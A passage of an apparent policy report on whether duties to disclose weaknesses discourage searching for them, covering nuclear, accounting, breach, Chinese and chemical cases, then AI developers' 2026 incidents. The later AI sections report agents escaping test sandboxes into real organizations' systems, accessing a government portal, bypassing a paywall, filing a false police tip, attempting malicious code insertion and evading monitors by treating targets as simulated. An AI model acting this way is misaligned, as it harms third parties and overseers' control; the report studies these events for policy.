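In October 2000, the NRC changed its reporting rules so that plants no longer had to report a condition merely because it was outside the design basis. They had to report it only if it made the plant significantly less safe or met another test in the rules. The NRC also extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60 and excluded faults that had ended more than three years before anyone discovered them. The agency wanted to stop collecting reports that had little value for safety and to spare plants the work of writing them.

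The change moved the lesser design faults out of the NRC's files and into the plants' own logs. If fear of reporting had been discouraging plants from rechecking their designs, they should have rechecked more after it. The reports can't show whether they did, because a plant that found a minor design fault in 2002 normally had no reason to report it. In 1997, plants filed about 18 licensee event reports per reactor, counting a shared report once for each reactor it covered. They now average only a few. Better equipment, the higher threshold and less searching would all have reduced the number, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

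In 2000, the agency also began rating plants partly on indicators that the plants calculate and submit themselves. One of these, as first written, counted unplanned power reductions of more than 20% that began within 72 hours of staff discovering a problem. Excluding later reductions made sense, since a plant that takes three days to plan a repair has the problem under control. But it also gave managers a reason to wait, and an inspector would have trouble telling whether they had delayed to plan the repair or to avoid the count.

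### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away the metal. In places, only a thin stainless steel lining still contained the reactor's pressure. According to UCS, the leak was small and had lasted several years. The owner knew of similar leaks at plants in South Carolina, Florida, New Jersey and France, but no rule required it to act on them.

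The limit on a leak depended on its source, which left room for reclassification. Plants could have no leakage through the walls of the cooling-water system, including the vessel. They could have a small flow from unidentified sources and a larger one from identified sources. A plant that exceeded any of these limits had to shut down within hours. According to UCS's commentary, workers at Davis-Besse and similar plants tended to put leaks in the two more lenient categories while the reactor was running.

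This may have been honest, because staff can usually confirm a leak through the wall only once the reactor is off and they can reach it. But the limits also gave operators a reason not to look for a leak's source. The reactor could keep running while the source of a small leak was unknown. If staff traced the same leak to a crack in the vessel, they had to shut the plant down, at a cost of perhaps $1m a day.

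Davis-Besse's staff did more than choose a lenient category. In 2001, the NRC asked Davis-Besse and similar plants how thoroughly they had inspected their reactor vessel lids for cracks. Boric acid deposits had hidden parts of Davis-Besse's lid during earlier inspections, but the company's answers were misleading about how much staff had seen. The plant was shut down for two years, the NRC fined the company $5.45m in 2005, and federal juries later convicted two employees of misleading the agency.

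An NRC task force made 51 recommendations after the discovery. By UCS's count, only four were to consider stricter requirements, and most of the rest were about enforcing existing ones better. One of the four was to consider requiring equipment that could detect smaller leaks, which would make it harder for operators to keep running a plant with a leak they didn't know about.

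## Did disclosure duties in other industries lead firms to find or record fewer weaknesses?

The NRC's counts of reported design faults don't distinguish nuclear plants that had no faults from plants that didn't look for them. Researchers can learn more from company accounts. When a company has to correct accounts it has already published (a restatement), the cause often turns out to be a faulty internal check, and researchers can look up whether the company had told investors about the fault at the time.

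### Testing the checks on company accounts

Accountants call these checks internal controls. One example is a rule that the clerk who adds a supplier to the payment system can't also approve payments to it. Like an AI safeguard, a control can fail without anyone noticing, because the books stay correct until someone makes a mistake or exploits the gap.

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX). Section 302, in force since August 2002, requires managers to evaluate their controls regularly. Section 404, which began to apply to larger companies in November 2004, requires managers to publish a yearly assessment of the controls and an outside auditor to give its own opinion. Smaller public companies are now permanently exempt from the auditor requirement.

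A company that finds a "material weakness" must disclose it even if the accounts contain no error. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires the company to look for weaknesses, which the American AI laws don't. A company that wants to disclose less therefore can't simply stop testing, and has more to gain from arguing that the weaknesses it found aren't material.

### When a deficiency becomes a material weakness

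Ge and McVay (2005) studied companies that had disclosed material weaknesses. They quote the 2004 auditing standard, which defined a material weakness as one or more "significant deficiencies" that left "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement getting past the controls. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to investors. A significant deficiency on its own was less serious, and managers had to report it to their auditor and the board's audit committee but not to the public.

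Suppose a company earns $40m a year and its accountants treat an error of $2m as material. One clerk, who handles $3m of payments a year, can both add suppliers and approve payments to them. If she could divert the whole $3m without anyone noticing, the gap is a material weakness even if nobody has stolen anything, and the company must tell investors. If the finance director's year-end review would reveal any shortfall above $1m, the gap is only a significant deficiency, and the company doesn't have to tell them.

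The company may sincerely but wrongly believe that the review is adequate, or it may have decided so only after working out what a disclosure would cost. An outsider can't easily tell which, because the judgment depends on how large an error could be and how likely it is, and no error has happened yet. A developer has the same discretion when it grades the severity of a jailbreak that no one has exploited.

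The auditors' regulator has since simplified the definition. A material weakness is now any deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, so a deficiency no longer has to count as significant first. Managers and auditors still have to judge how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. Since companies don't publish their lesser deficiencies, researchers can't count how many should have been classified as material weaknesses.

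### Most companies gave no warning

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and clearly had weak controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in the control reports published with the original accounts. The rest, and their auditors, had described the controls as effective. The share of these companies that reported their weaknesses also fell over time, so a decline in reported weaknesses in those years need not mean that controls were improving.

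A company might not report a weakness because it never found it, graded it as less serious, or hid it. Rice and Weber tried to separate finding from disclosing by looking at which companies didn't report. Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to report, as were larger companies and those that paid their auditors more for other services. Managers and auditors seem to have been responding to how disclosure would hurt them. But companies whose auditors put in more effort were more likely to report, which suggests that some of those that didn't report hadn't looked hard enough. Companies that had recently changed managers or auditors also reported more often, perhaps because newcomers had no earlier clean reports to defend.

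The sample leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it before it led to a restatement, so the 32.4% probably understates how often companies with weak controls report them. Some weaknesses may also have been clear only in hindsight, since a manager could reasonably have thought an error unlikely in 2005 and been proved wrong in 2007. Rice and Weber found that the law failed to bring most of the weaknesses in their sample to light in time. They did not compare these companies with similar ones that had no duty to disclose, so their results don't show whether the law made companies find fewer weaknesses.

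### Worse off for having reported

Companies may have stayed silent because disclosing weaknesses did not benefit them. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) compared the outcomes for companies that had disclosed weaknesses before a restatement with the outcomes for those that hadn't. According to *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, an American Accounting Association press release about the study, it examined 659 companies that restated between late 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had disclosed a material weakness beforehand. Another 314 admitted one when they restated, and the other 211 never explicitly did. Leaving out those 211, 30% of the companies disclosed a weakness before restating, close to the figure in the earlier study.

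The companies that had given warning generally fared worse:

| What happened after the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15% to 26% |
| New auditor | 6% to 9% |

The comparison allowed for the size of the errors, how long they had lasted and how the stock market reacted. Disclosing companies still fared worse when the researchers looked only at cases with evidence of deliberate misstatement. In the UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Weber explained that this is because investors who sue for misreporting have to establish intent, and a company that has announced a weakness can't plausibly claim it didn't know about the problem.

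In Kaplow and Shavell's theory, offenders confess only if the penalty for confessing is no greater than the average penalty for staying silent. Here, even after restatements exposed the silent companies, they did no worse than the candid ones, and a company that never had to restate would usually escape any penalty.

Still, the extra lawsuits may deter companies less than they seem to. Suppose that a lawsuit costs $20m and that disclosure raises the chance of one after a restatement from 30% to 37%. Disclosure then adds $1.4m to the company's expected lawsuit costs if it restates. If only one weakness in ten leads to a restatement, the average cost is $140,000 per disclosed weakness. Managers deciding whether to disclose might worry more about their own jobs, since the largest differences were in who was replaced.

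The researchers could not rule out every other explanation. Companies that disclosed may have had boards more willing to dismiss people, or problems that the size of the errors didn't capture. The study also covers what happened to companies after they chose whether to disclose, so it shows that managers had a reason to keep quiet but not that they kept quiet for that reason.

### What outside auditors changed

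Under Section 404, smaller companies report on their own controls without an auditor's opinion. *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (Audit Analytics, 2009) compares them with companies whose auditors gave one. Among companies that claimed effective controls, those without an auditor's opinion later restated their accounts at a 46% higher rate. Auditors may have caught weaknesses that managers missed or played down. But smaller companies also have fewer accountants and less elaborate systems, so they might have restated more often even if an auditor had reviewed their controls.

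Having an auditor was clearly not enough, because the companies in Rice and Weber's study that did not report weaknesses had auditors who agreed that their controls worked. Auditors are also in an awkward position because the companies they judge pay their fees.

Other evidence suggests that the disclosures companies do make are informative. CPA Practice Advisor described a study of some 14,000 auditors' opinions on the controls of large and mid-sized companies. About 1,500 of the opinions reported a material weakness, and in 127 of those cases, or 8.5%, a fraud was discovered within three years. The researchers concluded that weak controls are associated with a higher risk of unrevealed fraud. One of them, Ege, told the American Accounting Association (2017) that this might help explain why some companies are reluctant to report a weakness.

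The researchers identified frauds through settled class actions and federal enforcement. Rice and colleagues had found that companies that disclosed a weakness were more likely to face lawsuits and SEC action, so part of the link between reported weaknesses and fraud may exist because disclosure helps expose fraud. Roughly one opinion in nine reported a weakness, so the duty produced a good deal of information.

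### Keeping breach findings off paper

After a cyberattack, companies often hire outside specialists to find out how the attackers got in. Customers who sue can demand the specialists' report unless it is legally protected. American law protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice and documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore have their law firms hire the specialists, hoping this will protect the report. But in 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report, and other courts have made similar orders since.

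*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, conducted between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list every mistake. One lawyer commissioned reports about three-quarters of the time before the Capital One decision, and at most about a quarter of the time afterwards.

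When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether he could write that a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers also kept out recommendations, because if the investigators proposed nine improvements and the client made three, a later victim could point to the other six.

Some lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's defenses had been good. The written record therefore makes companies look better than they are, and those with the weakest defenses are the least likely to have a written account of what went wrong. Several investigators told the researchers that staff without a report to show their managers struggled to get money for repairs.

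Breach investigations may also have become narrower. Lawyers often preferred to hire a firm that had never worked for the client, because a court was more likely to see its work as legal advice. These firms had to learn the client's network while the attack was still under way. Investigators were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyers hadn't requested.

The closest parallel to red-teaming is the security work companies do before a breach, such as paying specialists to try to break in. Lawyers often can't keep the results of these exercises out of court, and some told the researchers that they toned down alarming assessments. One had told a security firm to leave a particularly bad report in draft. Yet most interviewees thought the idea that companies would test less was "more theoretical rather than real." They believed that the benefits of finding weaknesses far outweighed the legal risk.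 One lawyer reasoned that a company was very unlikely to suffer an incident caused by the same flaw an assessment had found. A few others worried that some clients would hold back on testing.

These opinions carry some weight because lawyers have little reason to play down a danger that makes their services more valuable. But people who sell or supervise security tests mainly meet companies that have decided to have one. Schwarcz and colleagues also did not interview companies' own chief lawyers, and they note that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. The threat in this case came from lawsuits. Laws that require companies to announce breaches require few details, so the study is most useful as evidence of one of a report's drawbacks, that someone may use it in court.

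*Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports that a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to assume that their communications with investigators would not be privileged and to give important updates by phone where possible.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The rule covers flaws in their own products and in products they use. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the ministry shares the reports with the police and with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. A company that reports a flaw therefore risks government hackers learning of it before a fix exists, a risk that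 no AI law creates.

Nearly three months after the rule took effect, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used in millions of devices and applications. He privately told the foundation that maintains it, as security researchers normally do. The ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. The ministry may have relied on a contract instead of the new rule.

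Researchers might have responded to the rule by disclosing less. In *Dragon tails*, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) used about 24,000 records of flaws in products from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5 to look for a decline. These companies often credit the people who report flaws, so the team could estimate how many reports came from Chinese organizations and check for changes when a draft of the rule became public in July 2020, when the final rule appeared in July 2021 and when it took effect that September.

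The study found no significant effect at Apple or VMware. Red Hat's credits to Chinese companies fell in April 2017, long before the rule. F5 had never credited a Chinese company.

Microsoft's credits to Chinese organizations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. Based on earlier trends, the team would have expected about 27 a month from then on, but the actual average was about 11. Most of the fall came from one company, the security firm Qihoo 360, which had earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and earned only 11 afterwards. The US government had put Qihoo 360 on a trade restriction list on June 5, 2020, and the team considered this a likelier cause than the draft rule.

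Reports with no credited organization rose by a similar amount at the same time. Microsoft may have stopped crediting Qihoo 360 for flaws that Qihoo 360 had already reported, or researchers may have kept reporting flaws without credit.

The records end in early 2022, only about half a year after the rule took effect, and companies can take months to fix and publish a flaw. The records also don't measure how hard anyone searched. If a researcher started reporting flaws to the ministry as well as to Microsoft, this data would look the same as before.

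Other signs suggest that Chinese researchers kept looking for flaws. At the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest held weeks after the rule took effect, entrants demonstrated 30 successful attacks on important American software, 40% more than at Pwn2Own, its international rival, that year, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*. Cary and Del Rosso also found 151 cybersecurity companies that together supply the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 flaws a year under a separate arrangement. Because the government was also encouraging the search with contracts and research grants, China is a poor guide to the effect of a reporting duty alone.

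Cary and Del Rosso found that a voluntary state database published fewer flaws after the rule took effect, and that it stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems in 2022. They thought the database was probably waiting for fixes before publishing, so the lower count does not mean that researchers had found fewer flaws.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) gives a more recent figure. It studies Project Glasswing, which gave some organizations access to a powerful AI model to help them find flaws. To check whether China had tightened its disclosure policy after the launch, the paper counts the independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products. The number rose from 50 to 57 a month. Many independent researchers work outside China, where the 48-hour rule doesn't bind them, so the increase is weak evidence about the rule's effect.

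The paper's reasoning suggests a better test of the 2021 rule. If a policy discourages Chinese vendors from disclosing, they should publish fewer flaws themselves, and outsiders should account for a larger share. This would bear more directly on internal red-teaming than credits in American products do, because researchers earn rewards or a reputation for finding flaws in other people's software, while a vendor that finds a flaw in its own mainly has a new problem to deal with.

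### Chemical companies that would rather not test

Since the 1970s, Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The act has never imposed a general duty to test chemicals before selling them.

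The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued since the 1990s that companies in this position do better to stay ignorant. Her argument is mostly about lawsuits. Someone who blames a chemical for an illness has to prove that it can cause the illness, which is very hard if nobody has studied it. A company that runs the study may be supplying the proof. Section 8(e) adds to the disadvantage of testing, since the company must also report a bad result to the regulator.

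Companies left many chemicals untested, or at least did not publish the results. The EPA estimated in 1998 that 43% of the roughly 3,000 chemicals made or imported in the largest volumes had no public results from basic toxicity tests, and only 7% had a full set. Makers of new chemicals must give the agency whatever safety data they have, but the GAO noted in 2005 that only about 15% of the notices they submitted contained any health or safety test data.

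We would expect this if a duty to report discouraged testing, but also if companies avoided paying for tests that nobody required. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without the duty, but the national law applied to all of them at once.

There is firmer evidence that some companies tested and kept the results to themselves. During an amnesty in the 1990s, companies handed over thousands of old studies they had not submitted. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25m fine, without admitting liability, after the EPA accused it of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. This included evidence from 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her unborn child. Many companies in the amnesty may have honestly believed that their results didn't show a substantial risk, which would make those cases closer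 to reclassification than concealment.

### Which response has the best evidence?

| Response | Case | What researchers or regulators found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced search | Chemicals | Many chemicals had no public safety tests | Weak, because cost alone could explain it |
| Reduced search | Breach investigations | Investigators hesitated to suggest extra tests | Weak, because it rests on a few accounts |
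| Reduced search | Security tests before a breach | Most people interviewed doubted that companies test less | Weak, and it points against the worry |
| Reduced search | China's rule | No clear fall in reports to foreign companies | Weak, and it points against the worry |
| Reclassification | Company accounts | Managers and auditors had wide discretion over what counted as material | Suggestive, because outsiders can't see the grading |
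| Reclassification | Security tests before a breach | Lawyers toned down assessments | Moderate, though nobody knows how often |
| Concealment | Company accounts | About two-thirds of restating companies with weak controls had given no warning | Strong evidence of silence, but not that managers knew |
| Concealment | Breach investigations | About half the lawyers normally advised against a written report | Moderate, and the practice is usually legal |
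| Concealment | Chemicals | Companies held back studies they had already done | Strong for individual cases, but not for how common it was |

The evidence that firms search less is the weakest, partly because tests that were never run leave no record. Rice and Weber got around a similar problem by starting with companies whose weaknesses had come to light anyway and checking what those companies had reported. A researcher could do the same with AI developers by collecting the serious jailbreaks that outsiders find soon after a model's release and checking which of them the developer had already recorded. This would require access to the developer's internal files. Records of the red team's hours would help distinguish a team that missed a flaw from one that stopped early.

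## How have AI developers treated the weaknesses they found in 2025 and 2026?

AI developers have not yet worked under a general duty to report weaknesses, so their recent conduct mostly shows what they do when disclosure is voluntary. The summer of 2026 also provided a rough test of whether reporting discourages red-teaming. One company's disclosure brought it bad publicity, and its rivals then had to decide whether to search their own records for similar failures.

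### Who published risk tests

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared what 13 developers had made public about their flagship models as of May 2025. Twelve had published tests of what their models could do, and nine had listed the risks they considered during development. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. All of these except AI21 Labs had also published measurements of how well their mitigations worked.

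The researchers suggested that liability explains the gap, because good capability results help to sell a model, whereas disclosing risks "could increase liability and the likelihood of lawsuits." They did not test this explanation, and liability alone can't account for the gap. Nine of the 13 companies are American and face much the same law, yet only three of those nine published risk results.

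The type of customer may explain some of the difference. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher on the index overall, and the researchers think this is because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and wants to see evaluations. But Amazon and Writer also sell mainly to businesses, and neither was among the four.

The count measures disclosure, so a company that tested thoroughly but kept the results private, or published them a month after release, would be counted the same as one that never tested.

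### One break-in leads to others

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). Staff went through 141,006 old test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By July 24 they had found that Claude, the company's model, had entered the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. The break-ins happened in six runs, about one in 23,500, and the earliest was in April.

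Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these incidents might never have been discovered.

All three took place in test environments run by Irregular, a startup that tests AI models' hacking skills. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the error until the review. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular then told the other affected developers in late July. Meta and Google therefore seem to have learned of their own models' break-ins because of Anthropic's review, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted.

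| What happened | When | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | It traced the attack after Hugging Face published a notice | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's role |
| Claude models broke into three organizations | From April | It reviewed old test records | July 30 |
| A Meta model broke into another company | May | Irregular told it | August 5 |
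| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | It gathered records for an outside reviewer | September 9 |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Irregular told it | September 18 |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal | June 18 | It discovered the intrusion in August | September 24 |

The table contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Irregular confirmed that the break-ins in its tests that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed were all part of the same issue. The attack on Hugging Face was separate. One search at one company therefore accounts for most of the discoveries.

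Meta made its statement within about a week of hearing from Irregular. Google took about seven weeks, and the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes that Google confirmed the break-ins after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. Irregular had given Google the finding, so Google's silence is closer to concealing a weakness than to searching less for weaknesses. However, the state laws arguably required none of these disclosures, and Google may have told the three companies privately.

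In the Australian case, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on September 10, at least ten days and perhaps almost six weeks later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report it.

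Later disclosures covered lesser incidents. On October 9, Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Later that month, it emerged that Claude had bypassed a paywall to access Georgia's aggregate vote counts. Anthropic had told the state two or three weeks earlier, according to Townhall's *This Rogue AI Agent Helped Itself to Georgia’s Election Data* (2026), and the White House had urged Georgia to publish the news. The state did so only after a journalist asked. Similarly, when the nuclear industry searched more in the 1990s, it found mostly minor faults.

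### Warnings that staff set aside

Staff could see some of the failures of 2026 before anyone treated them as important. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed models communicating in ways they weren't supposed to. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that nobody escalated the matter, as Congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anthropic.

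Anthropic had a comparable problem in training. Its automated monitors flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices, and human reviewers decide how to respond. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. The company has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. These reviewers had a growing backlog and no duty to report findings outside the company, so findings can be played down even without a reporting requirement.

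Developers can also grade outsiders' findings leniently. In July, a security researcher showed that an AI agent could break out of the protected area meant to confine it in a widely used desktop product. The maker graded his report as informative rather than critical, reasoning that part of the flaw lay in other software and the rest amounted to suggestions for extra protection. About half a million people were using the affected setup. The pseudonymous essayist harmoniousdiscourse, who recounts the case in *The Courtesy Regime*, thought the grade arguable.

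A developer can also revise its description of its own incident. In July, Anthropic described its three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. By September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It attributed its earlier confidence partly to wanting to disclose quickly. A regulator that required a final classification within 72 hours would probably have received the milder description. Anthropic's July description looks like an honest error, but a company that wanted a milder label could have stopped investigating then.

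### What disclosure cost

Casar wrote to Anthropic on August 10 in response to its July statement. Dissatisfied with the reply, he wrote again on September 2 to ask for the logs, how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized limits, and whether the company could affirm that there had been only three break-ins. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in a week later.

A company that had never reviewed its records could have truthfully said it knew of no break-ins, and probably would not have received such a letter. In this respect, the summer's events matched Arnold and Llerena's prediction that volunteers would attract more scrutiny.

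California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and sued the company on November 16, alleging that its testing had created a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If so, the company's own count of its failures has become evidence against it, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico's theory of self-audits predicts. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

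It is unclear how much of this trouble came from disclosure. Hugging Face had discovered the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could not have counted on its role staying hidden. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry and of assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls. A Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies, which an official confirmed on September 30, reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed anything.

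Staying silent did not reliably protect developers either. In November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's Russian news report *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. SpaceX's AI business had disclosed no comparable failure by early August. Meta had disclosed one, but the report does not list it among the defendants.

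Much of the criticism, including from Albanese, Casar and Bonta, was that companies had said too little or said it too late. Such criticism gives companies more reason not to hide the weaknesses they find, but not more reason to look for them.

### Did testing grow, shrink or move?

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on July 23. It soon resumed the internal ones, but outside partners' tests of unreleased models stayed suspended until late August. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and some of these were still on hold at the end of August. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have since cited their companies' pauses in testing and releases while calling for stricter rules, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026).

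The companies paused because the tests themselves had become dangerous, and they would have had the same reason to stop if nobody had required or expected disclosure. These pauses are therefore not examples of disclosure discouraging red-teaming.

In August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, its staff found a set that the July review had missed, including the fourth break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

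Anthropic did all this after the publicity and the first letter from Congress. If these had discouraged it from looking further, it could have stopped at three incidents. But it had already promised METR access to its records, and the prospect of METR finding what Anthropic had missed may have encouraged it to keep looking.

In the worked example, automation that cut the price of the search from $1m to $100,000 would also raise the break-even cost of a report from $875,000 to about $3.7m. Reading logs with an AI model is probably now cheap enough that a reporting duty would discourage it much less than it would discourage weeks of work by human experts. But cheap searches can miss problems. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would not have caught its most worrying incident, because the monitored model's written reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated.

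Anthropic also built new exercises that imitate the break-ins. In one that could not be solved within the permitted area, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The company published these figures although they reflect badly on models it sells. It also worked with the AI Security Institute on a review, published on October 23, of a July test in which Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

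Outside testing moved to more controlled conditions. Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to work without internet access by default, to check the isolation before each evaluation, and to have the model try to escape before the test begins. A monitor must also watch each run and stop it if the model strays. These steps add to the cost of every outside test, which may matter to small organizations, but trying to break the isolation is itself a kind of red-teaming.

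The monitors may also change what companies would have to report. If a monitor blocks a break-in, the developer learns nearly as much about the model as it would from a successful one, but a rule triggered by events would not require a report.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its total red-teaming hours before and after July, so it is unclear whether testing grew overall. The public record is clearest about Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet, and the company reported on September 25 that the agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The same day, Transluce, an outside research lab, reported what appeared to be a failed attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack another US government website.

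### Legal exposure and state reports

None of the companies in these cases, nor any of their staff, appears to have said publicly that legal exposure led the company to test less. The closest is OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, which concerns how the state treats a company that has disclosed, not how much testing it will do next. The lack of such statements is weak evidence against the worry that mandatory reporting discourages testing, because a company would be foolish to announce that it had stopped looking for faults to avoid lawsuits. The lawyers who described similar habits to Schwarcz and colleagues did so in research interviews, not public statements.

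No report to a state about these incidents seems to have become public either. California keeps such reports confidential, so a developer may have filed one without the public knowing. The state's first annual summary, due on January 1, 2027, could give the first indication. Bonta can also enforce SB 53, but The Vanguard's account of his suit mentions only the nuisance and unfair competition claims.

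Published figures depend heavily on what people count. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Bonta's office counts at least 80 for OpenAI, while Anthropic counts four serious incidents of its own. Inc. Russia reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI notified dozens of organizations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these cases had not been public. Depending on its threshold, a reporting rule could produce a handful of reports or thousands.

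### Companies that had nothing to say

In early August, harmoniousdiscourse listed developers that had disclosed no failure of this kind, among them Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the major Chinese companies. The essay argued that their silence was not evidence of either safety or concealment. Events soon supported this argument. Meta disclosed its break-in the same week, and Google, which had known about its own since late July, said nothing for another month and a half.

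The essay's other example contrasted the bad press that OpenAI and Anthropic had received with the little criticism directed at an unnamed lab whose models had misbehaved in a British government test. But that lab appears to have been Anthropic itself, since the AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in one of its tests. Outside testers can reveal problems that a company has kept quiet about, but only if the company lets them test its models.

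Every case in the table became public because somebody noticed a break-in or went looking for one. A developer that never reviewed its test records would be missing from the table, even if its models had broken into just as many systems. So would a developer that reviewed its records, found nothing and saw no reason to say so. The published cases are therefore poor evidence on whether disclosure discouraged some companies from looking.

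The published cases are also mostly about agents that got out of their tests, so they provide little evidence about ordinary red-teaming for jailbreaks. The GAO's tests are a better check on that. In the spring of 2026, its investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards on each in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the companies described their work to strengthen safeguards, and that Anthropic noted there were too few trials for the results to be statistically significant. The detailed findings omit the platforms' names and the methods, so outsiders can't check whether each company's own red team had already recorded the same weakness.

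## Do safe harbors and credit for self-identified findings bring more weaknesses to light?

When Anthropic admitted failures in 2026, a congressman responded with two letters, and OpenAI's count of its own failures ended up in a lawsuit against it. A safe harbor, which removes or limits penalties for those who find, report and fix a problem under stated conditions, would make such admissions less risky. Safe harbors have existed for decades in aviation, environmental law and the American nuclear weapons complex. There is fairly good evidence, at least in aviation, that they bring in more reports, but much weaker evidence that they make anyone look harder for problems.

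### What each protection removes

Lawmakers have several ways to protect a company that reports a weakness, and each removes a different part of R, the company's loss from reporting.

| Protection | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The regulator's fines and suspensions | Lawsuits, bad publicity, delay and staff time |
| Reduced penalties | Part of the fine | The rest of the fine, and everything that immunity leaves |
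| Limits on use as evidence | The help that a report gives to regulators or people who sue | Cases built on other evidence, bad publicity and delay |
| Confidentiality | Bad publicity, and tip-offs to people who might sue | Fines and delay |

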